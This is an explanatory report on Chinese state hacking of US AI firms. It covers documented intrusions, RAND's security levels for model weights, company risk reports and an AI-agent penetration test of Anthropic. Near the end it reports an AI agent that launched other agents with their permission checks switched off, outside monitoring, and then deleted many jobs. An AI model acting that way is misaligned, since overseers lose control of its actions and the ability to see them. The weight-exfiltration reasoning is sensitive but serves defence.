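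The same reasoning applies to AI. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips, which makes it the hardest step for a company that is short of them. Stolen weights let the company skip that training, and stolen methods help it get more out of the chips it has. The January change should have weakened this motive a little, and the November rule should have strengthened it.

But the controls can't be the original motive, because the army officers US prosecutors charged in 2014 had allegedly been stealing industrial secrets for years before any of the controls existed.

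The November rule also abolished the export classification for model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had said it would not enforce. This makes little difference to theft, because hackers bypass export controls and American companies do not sell the weights of their best models to China.

### What the security minister said about American models

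The best of these models are now very good at hacking, which also gives Chinese intelligence its own reason to want them. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, who runs the MSS, published an article on AI risks in the journal of China's internet regulator. He named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). Chen wrote that "some countries and organizations" can now quickly find many flaws, link them into an attack and complete complex hacking tasks. He called this a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure.

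Chen was writing about defense, among other topics. He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China, and he did not discuss China's own hacking. His first worry was that hostile forces would use AI to spread political rumors. He also complained about foreign export controls and "closed-source ecosystems", meaning models whose makers do not release the weights. In Cowhig's (2026) translation, he calls AI "the main arena of global technological competition".

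An intelligence chief who believes Chen's article has good reasons to want a copy of Mythos, though the article is not evidence of a plan to steal anything. His staff could run it against Chinese networks and repair the flaws before the Americans found them, or run it against American networks. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, had been blunter in June, calling Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not safely leave in American hands alone, according to Shen (2026), in *Mutually assured disruption?*.

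Almost anyone can rent an AI model, but its developer can't watch a stolen copy or shut it off, which is probably the main attraction of theft for a spy agency. Anthropic reported in September that a Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates at a university in Hunan, had used Claude to look for software flaws and found several that the maker of a major security product did not know about. The group didn't need to steal any weights, but Anthropic could observe them because Claude was running on the company's own service.

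### Chips, age and factories

A stolen model has to be loaded onto chips before anyone can use it. The trillion-parameter model needs a terabyte of fast memory just to hold its weights. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so running one copy takes eight of them, which fit in a single standard server. That is about 1 percent of the November threshold, and any large intelligence service could get the hardware.

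A company would need thousands of such servers to offer the stolen model to millions of customers. So the controls probably make stolen weights much less valuable commercially, but hardly less valuable to hackers. People who argue that China couldn't use a stolen model because it lacks chips seem to be thinking only of commercial use.

Weights also lose value as other models catch up, so a thief who wants to stay at the frontier has to keep stealing new ones. Five days after Shen reported Zhou's warning, Mallett (2026), in *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model*, reported that a new Chinese model rivaled Mythos at finding flaws. If that is right, a copy of Mythos was worth much less to the MSS in July than it had been in the spring. Better training methods also make existing models cheaper to match. If the computing power needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight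 months, a model that cost $500 million to train would cost about $180 million to match after one year and about $60 million after two.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some methods give an advantage for only weeks and others for years, depending on how soon someone else discovers them or something better replaces them.

A stolen chip layout works only in the manufacturing process it was designed for, which for an advanced American chip is usually at a factory in Taiwan. A Chinese manufacturer would have to redraw the layout, probably for a less advanced process, which would make the chip larger, slower or hotter.

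The thief can't easily send the layout to the original factory either. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes an earlier US rule that requires manufacturers to get a license before shipping chips to certain blacklisted Chinese developers. The November rule goes further, because the government presumes that an advanced logic chip from a designer it has not approved is a restricted data-center chip, and manufacturers now have fewer ways to show otherwise. An unknown customer whose design resembled Nvidia's newest processor would also have to explain where it came from.

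### Gilli and Gilli on why copying is hard

The most developed argument that stolen designs are worth less than people fear comes from research on weapons. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that imitation is worthwhile only if the imitator's industry can turn a foreign design into a working product and the know-how spreads before the product becomes obsolete. They think growing complexity has undermined both conditions.

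A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 of 2015 runs on 5.6 million. With so many parts, tiny errors can ruin the whole aircraft. Three loose screws sticking out less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

Gilli and Gilli call the ability to use foreign knowledge "absorptive capacity", which includes laboratories, test facilities, skilled workers and experience from earlier projects. The Soviet Union learned from an American spy ring how the US Navy made quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make similar ones.

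Much of the remaining knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have learned it by doing the work and cannot fully write it down. Gilli and Gilli quote Ashton Carter, a former US defense secretary, and his coauthors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." Even the owners of tacit knowledge can lose it. When the United States needed more of a nuclear warhead material code-named Fogbank, it could not reproduce what it had made in the 1980s, because it had kept few records and nearly all the experts had left. Recovering the process took ten years and over $90 million.

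Gilli and Gilli test the argument on two rising powers. Imperial Germany matched HMS Dreadnought, the most advanced British battleship, within three to five years of its appearance in 1906, although it had little experience and, at first, an admiral who obstructed the research. China began work on a stealth fighter in the 1990s with far more money, foreign investment and stolen information. They judged that its J-20 was still inferior to the American F-22 twenty years later.

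### The replies

The political scientist Robert Farley accepted the argument for stealth aircraft but doubted that it applied much more widely. In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), he wrote that many of the weapons people worry about, such as cruise and ballistic missiles, are much easier to master. He objected to comparing stealth with Dreadnought, which mostly rearranged existing technology, whereas stealth required new research. In his view, the closer modern equivalent to Dreadnought would be precision-guided weapons, which China seems to have copied rather well. He also thought legal cooperation, such as joint production, might spread technology better than hacking does.

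Farley had also noted that China was ahead of everyone except the United States in stealth. Gilli and Gilli answered in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that second place may be worth little when a slightly imperfect aircraft shows up on enemy radar. That is a fair point about fighters, but it applies much less to AI, where a model slightly behind the best can still write software or find security flaws.

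Others reply that theft can help a country without closing the gap. James Anderson, a former senior Pentagon official, said that espionage had made the J-20 "more advanced than it otherwise would be", according to The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023). Mauro Gilli said in an interview with Gady (2019) that having foreign designs is much better than not having them, but that people exaggerate the benefit, since stolen designs may be out of date, hard to understand or missing instructions for making certain materials. Both men can be right, because Anderson compared the J-20 with the aircraft China would have built unaided, while Gilli and Gilli compared it with the F-22.

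### Which stolen items escape these limits

Chip manufacturing looks much like the industries Gilli and Gilli had in mind. A factory that stole TSMC's process design kit would, roughly like the Soviet propeller makers, have a good description of something its machines and staff could not produce. Stolen layouts would be little more useful. A logic description would be more useful because China has capable chip designers who could adapt it, but they would still have to get the chip made at a factory that would take their order.

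The argument mostly does not apply to model weights, because they are a finished product and a perfect copy costs almost nothing. A thief can use the model without understanding why it works, but would struggle to build its successor without the tacit knowledge of the engineers who trained it.

AI methods fall somewhere in between. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a stolen training recipe helps only someone with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out. Chinese developers clearly have the engineers. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several tests, although the company trained them with about a tenth of the computing power, according to the same report. Many important methods are also compact and easy to explain, including the attention mechanism behind nearly all modern language models. In Farley's terms, they are closer to Dreadnought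 than to stealth. The main obstacle for a laboratory like DeepSeek is probably a shortage of chips.

None of these obstacles limits the use of stolen evaluation results and research plans. A Chinese laboratory that reads about an American rival's failed experiment can cancel its own version the same day, without needing a factory, more chips or unwritten know-how it lacks.

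## What is documented about intrusions at AI companies and research groups?

Nobody has publicly confirmed that Chinese state hackers have stolen the weights of a frontier model. The documented cases are more modest. One China-linked group searched a medical research institution's email for AI and many other subjects, another sent malware to OpenAI employees, and a third tried to steal the passwords of AI policy experts.

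### UNC6508 and the medical researchers

The most detailed account is Google's *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor* (Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair, June 2026). It describes a campaign by a group Google calls UNC6508 against hospitals, universities, military health institutions, professional associations and health regulators. Google found the group's malware at multiple organizations in the United States and Canada.

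In September 2023 the group broke into a North American medical research institution's server for REDCap, web software that hospitals and universities use to build surveys and databases for medical studies. Google could not establish how, but it saw the group looking for vulnerable old versions of REDCap at several organizations. Administrators can keep old versions running beside the current one, so a forgotten copy is a likely explanation.

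Three months later the hackers planted custom malware, which Google calls INFINITERED, in REDCap's files. One part recorded the usernames and passwords that people typed into the login page, encrypted them and hid them in a database table that REDCap already used for login sessions. Another part accepted commands hidden in a cookie, a small piece of data that a browser sends with each page request. A third part copied the malware into each new version of REDCap as administrators installed it, so upgrading, normally the right response to a security flaw, did not remove the intruders.

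The malware collected passwords for more than a year. The hackers used logins taken from REDCap to get into an administrator account on the institution's network, so somebody had apparently used the same password for both.

They then used the administrator's powers to create a content compliance rule. Such rules, a standard feature of business email services, let an administrator act on any message that contains certain words, for example to stop staff from sending out patient records. The hackers called their rule "Patroit", presumably meaning "Patriot". It covered nearly 150 keywords, search terms and email addresses, according to The Next Web's *A built-in Google Workspace feature became a Chinese espionage group’s favourite exfiltration*. Whenever a message to or from the institution's staff matched, the mail system sent a blind copy, invisible to both sender and recipient, to a Gmail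 account the hackers controlled.

The mail server had no malware and produced no odd traffic, so ordinary security tools had little to detect. An administrator could have found the rule by reviewing the log of rule changes, a check Google now recommends.

### What the search terms show

The rule covered foreign policy, military strategy and equipment, AI, drones, offensive hacking programs and medical research. It also contained the email addresses and phone numbers of people in these fields. Several terms were misspelled, which suggested to Google that somebody maintained the list by hand.

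One term was "Chikungunya", a mosquito-borne disease. An outbreak that began in the Chinese province of Guangdong in July 2025 infected more than 16,000 people. If the hackers added the word because of the outbreak, they were still updating their list nearly two years after the break-in, and somebody in China was probably telling them what to look for.

The hackers wrote the list for use in a real operation, so their interest in AI was genuine. But the list is weak evidence that they stole AI technology. UNC6508's only reported thefts were of passwords and email, and Google has not said what was in the copied emails. Google mentioned AI first in its headline, but every victim it described works in or around medicine. Staff at a medical research institution might well discuss AI for reading scans, or a project shared with the military, but the institution is unlikely to have the weights of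 a frontier model.

Google attributed the campaign to UNC6508 with "high confidence", but this only means it is confident that one group carried out the intrusions, because they shared servers and malware and hit similar victims. Its published reasoning for the connection to China is mainly that the group's interests match those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored spying. Google calls the group "PRC-nexus" and has not named a ministry, a contractor or a person behind it. The hackers tried to hide who they were by reaching the administrator account and the Gmail account only through internet addresses in the United States, one of which belonged to a hijacked home router.

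CyberScoop's *Google exposes China espionage group that’s been lurking in networks undetected* was less cautious and described UNC6508 as acting on the Chinese government's orders. That is probably right, since it is hard to think of anyone else who would want both American military plans and news of a disease in Guangdong, but Google has not published evidence of such orders.

Patrick Whitsell of Google told CyberScoop that the known victims are "likely" only "a fraction of a larger campaign". He based this on the breadth of the search terms and on how long the group had stayed hidden, and said that Google was still investigating several suspected break-ins. His estimate is an informed guess, but the mismatch between the search terms and the known victims supports it, because hackers who wanted naval and drone secrets are unlikely to have stopped at medical schools. Google has disabled the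 Gmail account, but the group is still active and has since been found using AI inside breached cloud systems.

### The 2024 emails to OpenAI employees

In May 2024, two years before Google published its report, hackers tried to get into a leading AI company. Fewer than ten people received an email from someone who claimed to use ChatGPT and wanted help with it. Anyone who opened the contents of the attached file, "some problems.zip", would have seen a document listing ChatGPT error messages while a program called SugarGh0st installed itself in the background. SugarGh0st lets an outsider control the computer, record keystrokes, take screenshots and copy files.

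The email security company Proofpoint described the campaign that month. Its *Security Brief* reported that all the recipients seemed to be directly connected to one leading American AI organization, which it did not name. OpenAI identified itself in an October report, which Fiegerman (2024) covered in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) describes the same malware and file name, so the two companies were almost certainly writing about the same emails.

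OpenAI said its security systems had blocked the messages before they reached employees' corporate inboxes, and it reported no loss. The hackers had also written to some employees' personal accounts, which a company's mail filter does not protect, and OpenAI did not say what happened to those messages. It learned about the campaign from an outside source whose security team had seen the emails. Without that tip, it might never have known who was behind them.

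The attribution is weaker than in the UNC6508 case. Cisco's security research group, Talos, had found signs that SugarGh0st's operators worked in Chinese. Proofpoint saw the same signs in earlier campaigns but said it had no further evidence to strengthen the attribution. It also could not tie the campaign to a specific state objective with high confidence, though it thought the hackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI. OpenAI called the group "suspected China-based". Neither Proofpoint nor OpenAI accused a Chinese government agency.

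SugarGh0st is a modified version of Gh0st RAT, an old program that many Chinese-speaking hackers use, so the malware alone does not show who was responsible. Whoever was using it had interests beyond AI. Proofpoint had also seen SugarGh0st sent to an American telecommunications company, an international media organization and a South Asian government body, and Cisco Talos found it hidden behind conference invitations and government documents.

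Proofpoint first observed the malicious files on 8 May 2024, the same day Reuters reported on American plans to restrict Chinese access to generative AI. Proofpoint pointed out that the campaign coincided with the report, but the hackers can hardly have built the files in response to it that same day. They may have been reacting to American restrictions in general, which Washington had been discussing and tightening for some time.

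The same group also seems to have used ChatGPT. OpenAI found a set of accounts on the hackers' infrastructure and banned them. The users had asked about known software flaws, subjects that would interest government employees, and attachment names that mail filters would let through. OpenAI judged that the answers gave them nothing they could not have found elsewhere.

### TA419 and the AI policy experts

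In July 2026 another group targeted people who study and advise on AI policy. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) was the first public report on the group, which the company calls TA419 and describes as "China-aligned".

*China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a series of emails that began on 8 July and appeared to come from Lynne Parker, a former principal deputy director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Later emails used the name of Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign policy expert. The first message contained nothing harmful and invited the recipient to join an "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or to help with a Senate Foreign Relations Committee report on AI export controls, neither of which existed. Only people who replied received a link, which led through several redirections to a fake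 login page for OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service.

A one-time code sent to the victim's phone would not have stopped this attack. The false page immediately passed everything the victim typed to the real Microsoft site, so the password and the code both worked. Microsoft then sent back a session cookie, the token that keeps a user logged in, and the hackers kept a copy, which let them use the account without logging in. TA419 had built the page from a free toolkit and added improvements, including one that ticked "Keep me signed in" so that the stolen session would last longer. Proofpoint recommends passkeys, which protect against this because a passkey works only on the website it was created for.

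At least one target recognized the deception. Alex Engler, a former White House official who runs a technology policy center at the University of Pennsylvania, told Reuters that the email from "Parker" had "felt slightly, nebulously off". After asking others in the field, he realized that he was dealing with an impostor (*Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*, Reuters story carried by ChinaTechNews, 2026). The real Parker knew of two people who had received such messages. Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets at a handful of organizations but did not name them, and nobody has publicly identified a person whose account the hackers entered.

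Some headlines gave a different impression. *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (Greig, 2026) lists universities, think tanks and law firms as the targets' employers, but no AI company. The headline *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee* (DiMolfetta, 2026) is accurate but easy to misread. In February 2026, TA419 impersonated a senior Anthropic employee to approach a think-tank analyst who works on AI policy. Impersonation takes only a name and a plausible email address, so it isn't evidence of a breach at Anthropic.

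Proofpoint based its attribution on the group's malware, servers and choice of targets. Other hackers can share or imitate malware and servers. The targets are more persuasive in this case because they fit a pattern going back to at least April 2025. Since then TA419 has tried to steal passwords from American and Japanese think tanks, defense contractors, universities and law firms. It has registered web domains that imitate those of Japan's defense minister, the Heritage Foundation in Washington and an association that handles Japan's ties with Taiwan. China is the obvious government to want information from all these targets. Proofpoint has not said which Chinese agency TA419 works for, if any. The Chinese Embassy did not immediately reply to Reuters, and Beijing has long denied carrying out cyberespionage.

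### What policy knowledge is worth

Proofpoint told Reuters that the targets included experts on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy. Their email is unlikely to contain anything that would help an engineer build a model, and Proofpoint said the choice of targets suggested "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone".

The most practical use of such knowledge is early warning. For example, a Chinese AI company that had known in July where the government would set the threshold in its November 2026 rule on data centers could have moved its work to smaller, unconnected data centers, or bought extra computing time while it still could. There is no evidence that any company did this with stolen information. But think-tank experts often comment on drafts and hear which options officials are considering, and law firms know how their clients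 plan to comply.

Knowing what the other side's policy advisers think also helps negotiators judge which threats are serious and where there is room for concessions. In July and August 2025, during trade talks between the two governments, a different China-aligned group, TA415, sent similar emails to American specialists in trade and economic policy, according to The Hacker News (2025). TA415 posed as the chair of the House committee on competition with China and as the US-China Business Council.

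The MSS also has its own reasons to follow this debate. According to Martin, minister Chen Yixin wrote in September that cybersecurity was entering a phase of "AI versus AI". If Chen believes American models can find flaws in Chinese infrastructure, he presumably wants to know who will be allowed to use them and how soon.

Hackers can also use a stolen mailbox for further intrusions. It shows them who advises whom, and a message sent from a real colleague's account is much more convincing than one from an impersonator using another account. Policy experts are also easier to reach than the officials they advise, because they work outside the government's protected networks and routinely receive invitations from strangers.

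This is normal work for an intelligence service. Governments have long tried to learn what their rivals are planning, and the United States surely does the same to China. TA419's activity therefore belongs in an account of Chinese hacking aimed at AI, but it should not be counted as theft of AI technology.

### The 2023 breach of OpenAI's discussion forum

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their latest work, and stole details from the discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI*. This is the only publicly known case of an outsider taking information about OpenAI's technology from inside the company, and it has no known connection to China.

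OpenAI's executives told staff and the board about the breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public. It became public in July 2024, when The New York Times reported it, citing two people familiar with the incident, according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*. The company did not tell the FBI either, Fortune (2024) reported. It reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and it believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

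OpenAI's conclusion that no foreign government was involved may well be correct, but the company reached it without help from the FBI and has not published its evidence. Outsiders should be about as cautious with a company's finding of this kind as with a finding that a foreign government was involved.

It is also hard to know how much the loss mattered, because an intruder without access to the weights could still have learned from the forum a method valuable to OpenAI's competitors.

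The OpenAI forum breach started an argument inside the company about security. According to the Times, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an employee, sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. He was warning about possible future thefts and did not claim in the memo that China was behind the breach.

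Criminals also attack the AI industry. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how a group called TeamPCP tampered with AI software that other companies build into their products. The group then tried to move from that software into its victims' wider networks so it could demand ransoms. Google does not attribute TeamPCP to the Chinese state, so an intrusion at an AI company or one of its suppliers is not by itself a reason to suspect the Chinese government.

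### Have Chinese state hackers stolen a frontier model's weights?

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of Chinese state hackers stealing an AI model. No AI company has announced such a theft, no prosecutor has charged anyone with one, and no US agency has publicly accused China of one. In the case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the hackers used Claude to attack other organizations and did not steal the model. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, published on 5 December, summarizes the newest reporting, a Financial Times article. That article is about how well the companies could resist such a theft and does not report that one has happened.

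The absence of a known case of a stolen frontier model is some evidence that none has been stolen, because many people would have a reason to publicize one. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that China is stealing American AI on a large scale, yet the highest-profile method it cites is distillation. An advocacy group that knew of a stolen frontier model would surely have put it first. US agencies are also willing to make accusations, and in September they accused six China-based companies of distilling American models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Information also leaks out of AI companies, as the forum breach showed.

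The lack of public reports is weak evidence that no theft has occurred. A company whose model weights are stolen may not have to tell the public. American breach-notification laws mostly protect personal data, such as names and medical records, and OpenAI used much the same distinction when it decided in 2023 not to disclose a breach. Companies also have strong reasons not to volunteer the news, which would alarm investors and customers and invite regulation.

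The government might know about thefts it has not disclosed. The FBI worked on the QTFY case for seven years before a court unsealed the affidavit. If an American spy agency learned of a theft by intercepting the thieves' communications, it would have even less reason to announce the theft, because it could lose the source by doing so.

A stolen model would also be unlikely to appear in public. A Chinese company that sold access to a copy of Claude or GPT would risk someone recognizing it. An intelligence service could run the model on its own servers for years, and the only sign outsiders might see is an improvement in its hacking.

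Finally, the victim may not know it has been hacked. UNC6508 was active at the medical research institution from September 2023 to November 2025. Google seems to have known about the group for part of that time. It had been tracking UNC6508 since early 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Target Medical, Military, and AI Research in North America*, though CyberScoop gives late 2025 as the date of discovery. Google's full report followed in June 2026, 33 months after the break-in. If hackers had entered an AI company in March 2024 and the case had followed the same timetable, the public would be hearing about it only now. However, a leading AI company probably watches its network more closely than a medical school does, and terabytes of weights are harder to smuggle out than emails.

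## Could state hackers steal a leading AI model?

State hackers could probably steal a leading AI model if a capable government made it a priority. According to Mehta, Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that its defenses were not strong enough to stop government-backed hackers who use advanced techniques. The theft would still be difficult. People in the field usually rate the difficulty on a five-level scale that RAND published in 2024.

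### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, mostly from government, AI companies and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from cracking passwords and bribing employees to a military takeover of the data center. RAND then sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and defined a security level (SL) for each. A company reaches a level when its protection would probably defeat the corresponding group.

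| Level | Attacks it should withstand | Typical attackers | Some of the protections RAND adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and hackers who attack everyone at random | Login codes or keys as well as passwords, standard security products |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attacks | Individual professionals, and skilled groups making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security tests |
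| SL3 | Attacks by crime syndicates and insiders | Large criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Software that makes weights hard to copy, stricter approval for access |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, audited hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The same states, on the few operations they care about most | A fully isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers |

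The security level a company needs depends on who the attacker is and how hard they try. A company at level 2 should usually be safe from a Chinese contractor that scans the whole internet for unpatched gateways. If the MSS gave a skilled team a large budget and several years to steal one company's weights, that company would need level 5.

The scale summarizes expert opinion rather than direct measurements. The experts mostly agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed much more about the top two levels. Some thought the level 3 protections would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

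### What separates level 3 from levels 4 and 5

At level 3, employees work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. RAND expects leading state hackers to have a large stock of software flaws that nobody else knows about, so at level 4 it recommends building the most important protections into hardware. The storage for the weights is also isolated from other systems. At level 5, the weights sit on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers. Those copies are the hardest to protect because customers have to reach them over the internet.

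A hardware limit on outgoing data can slow the theft of a model, because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. If a server produces 10,000 word fragments a second, at four bytes each, it sends out 40 kilobytes a second. A thief limited to that rate would need about 290 days to copy a one-terabyte model. But a thief who controlled 100 such servers could copy a different piece from each and finish in about three days. Researchers are also harder to limit than customers, because they sometimes need to move whole models between machines. RAND's experts disagreed about these limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and burdened legitimate users little, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful.

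They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, and others considered such a cut unnecessary or unrealistic. RAND thinks better interfaces would make the choice easier, since an engineer who can run and test a model but not copy it is much less of a risk.

Hackers may tamper with hardware or software before the company buys it from a supplier. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an outsider full remote control of a device. At level 4, the company has to audit the code in its staff's devices, and at level 5 it should make its own hardware and software or buy them from an extremely reliable source. RAND also recommends two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5, so that one unknown flaw does not expose the weights.

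An attacker can bypass all of these protections by stealing one badly protected copy of the weights. Lisa Thiergart said in *Security*, a talk she gave after the RAND report came out, that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware, including laptops. A company that allows this does not meet even RAND's level 2 requirements, however secure its data centers are.

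RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the government's security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt at a level 5 standard for AI data centers. The standard is designed so that companies could update it as technology changes and lose as little productivity as possible.

### The December 2026 assessments

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. It cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and that this was well below what they would need against China.

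Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's systems, and that the company limits what it publishes about its security to avoid helping attackers, according to AsiaOne. OpenAI and RAND did not respond to Reuters.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable, because an outsider cannot tell whether a company enforces a two-person rule or how many forgotten copies of a model it has. But outsiders have to guess partly because Anthropic is secretive, and its own published documents suggest about the same level as the assessments do.

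Before December, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, had described the security of the leading AI companies as "broadly equivalent" to level 3. This is slightly more favorable than Rosen's judgment, but the difference matters little for Chinese state hacking because RAND did not design level 3 to stop states.

The assessments became public two days after the US National Security Agency warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. Those discoveries give foreign intelligence services another reason to want whatever the companies used to make them.

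### What the companies say about their own security

In an appendix to its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it aims to protect its most capable models against most non-state attackers, such as criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excluded from this aim state programs that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders".

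Anthropic's surprisingly broad definition of a sophisticated insider covers anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. Its security goal therefore doesn't cover theft by the employees who could most easily steal a model, whereas RAND's level 3 is supposed to stop disgruntled employees. So on paper, Anthropic was aiming for slightly less than full level 3, as Rosen said in December. Its actual protection may be better than its stated goal.

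The ten protections in the appendix match several RAND levels. Staff log in with physical security keys, which RAND requires at level 2. A second employee has to approve access to the weights, a typical level 3 measure. Employees' devices run only approved software, which RAND asks for at level 4. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, but it described these limits as network controls, while RAND asks for hardware-enforced limits at level 4.

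The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still excludes skilled state attackers and sophisticated insiders. According to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic admits in the report that it cannot yet stop them, and no other frontier developer can either. The company again lists ten protections, but it redacted its caveats on six, and readers can't tell which six.

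Anthropic also expects the problem to get worse, because it keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies and because attackers' abilities are improving faster than defenses. It adds that stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive as the company closes easier routes by getting better at checking who its customers are and preventing distillation.

The blog commentary also describes an incident that shows how hard it is to monitor a busy research cluster. An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. The agent followed old instructions and launched other agents with their permission checks switched off, and Anthropic's monitoring did not cover any of them. The company found out only because one agent deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes the deletion was an accident but has no records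 to confirm this. Nothing indicates that the agents touched any weights, but an intruder who took over an unmonitored agent and deleted nothing might have gone unnoticed.

A company's weights can be no safer than the cloud provider that stores them, according to one outside critic. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic had promised protection against corporate spies, including any who might work for its own cloud providers, and probably could not deliver it. The argument depends on how one reads the promise, but the point about cloud providers applies to any developer that rents its computers.

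METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a 2025 comparison, found that 11 companies' policies covered the security of model weights. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used RAND's security levels to set its goals, with higher levels for models that could speed up AI research. OpenAI's 2025 framework described the protections the company would use but didn't aim for a RAND level. These policies describe what companies intend to do, so outsiders can't use them to work out what level any company has reached.

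### The Cathedral intrusion

The public rarely sees how well an AI company's defenses work in practice. One example came in October 2026, when the security startup Cathedral told Anthropic that the startup's AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026) reported in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that Anthropic confirmed limited access to its sales, human resources and IT systems.

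The AI startup Cathedral says it broke into Anthropic's internal systems within 12 hours, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which summarizes a Washington Post story. The Post had reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report. Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. According to Anthropic, Cathedral first spent several days trying to break into the company's own software and failed. It then got in through flaws in commercial products that Anthropic and other companies use for sales and administration. The 12-hour figure evidently leaves out the failed days.

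Cathedral reached meeting notes, salaries, job offer details and Slack conversations about advanced AI models. Anthropic said the systems also held some business contacts and basic account records. It said Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations with Claude or the code or weights of its AI systems. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic has found no sign that anyone else used the same flaws.

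Cathedral saw the result as a warning to American companies, because weaknesses in ordinary business software had been enough to endanger one of the most advanced of them. Anthropic said that Cathedral had exaggerated what the result meant for national security, broken some of the program's rules and not fully disclosed what it did once inside. Cathedral said it had accessed as little data as possible. Both have an interest in their version, since Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the US government, and Anthropic needs customers to trust it with their data.

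Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, read the report at the Post's request and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said that every company struggles with outside software that connects to its systems, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

His criticism closely matches RAND's level 3, which calls for a company to make sure that its suppliers' security is as good as its own. Here a supplier's product was the way in. Anthropic had already had trouble with a supplier in April 2026, when contractors at data-labeling firms exploited a flaw to get an access key for Claude Mythos Preview. They could use the model for about two weeks but did not get its weights, and Anthropic closed the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

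The intrusion is only weak evidence about how safe the weights are. Cathedral did not reach them, but it says it deliberately limited what it looked at. A Chinese state team would not have to follow a bug bounty program's rules, could wait months between steps and might bribe an employee. But Anthropic noticed some of the activity on its own, and it probably monitors its sales software less closely than the systems that hold the weights.

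The Slack conversations may be the more worrying loss, because they could have revealed AI methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues made a separate five-level scale for protecting such methods. A company could reach level 5 for protecting its weights and still have its best ideas stolen through a chat program.

### Isolation or speed

AI companies could be much more secure if they were willing to develop new models more slowly. Rosen told the Financial Times that the companies would have to cut their systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information.

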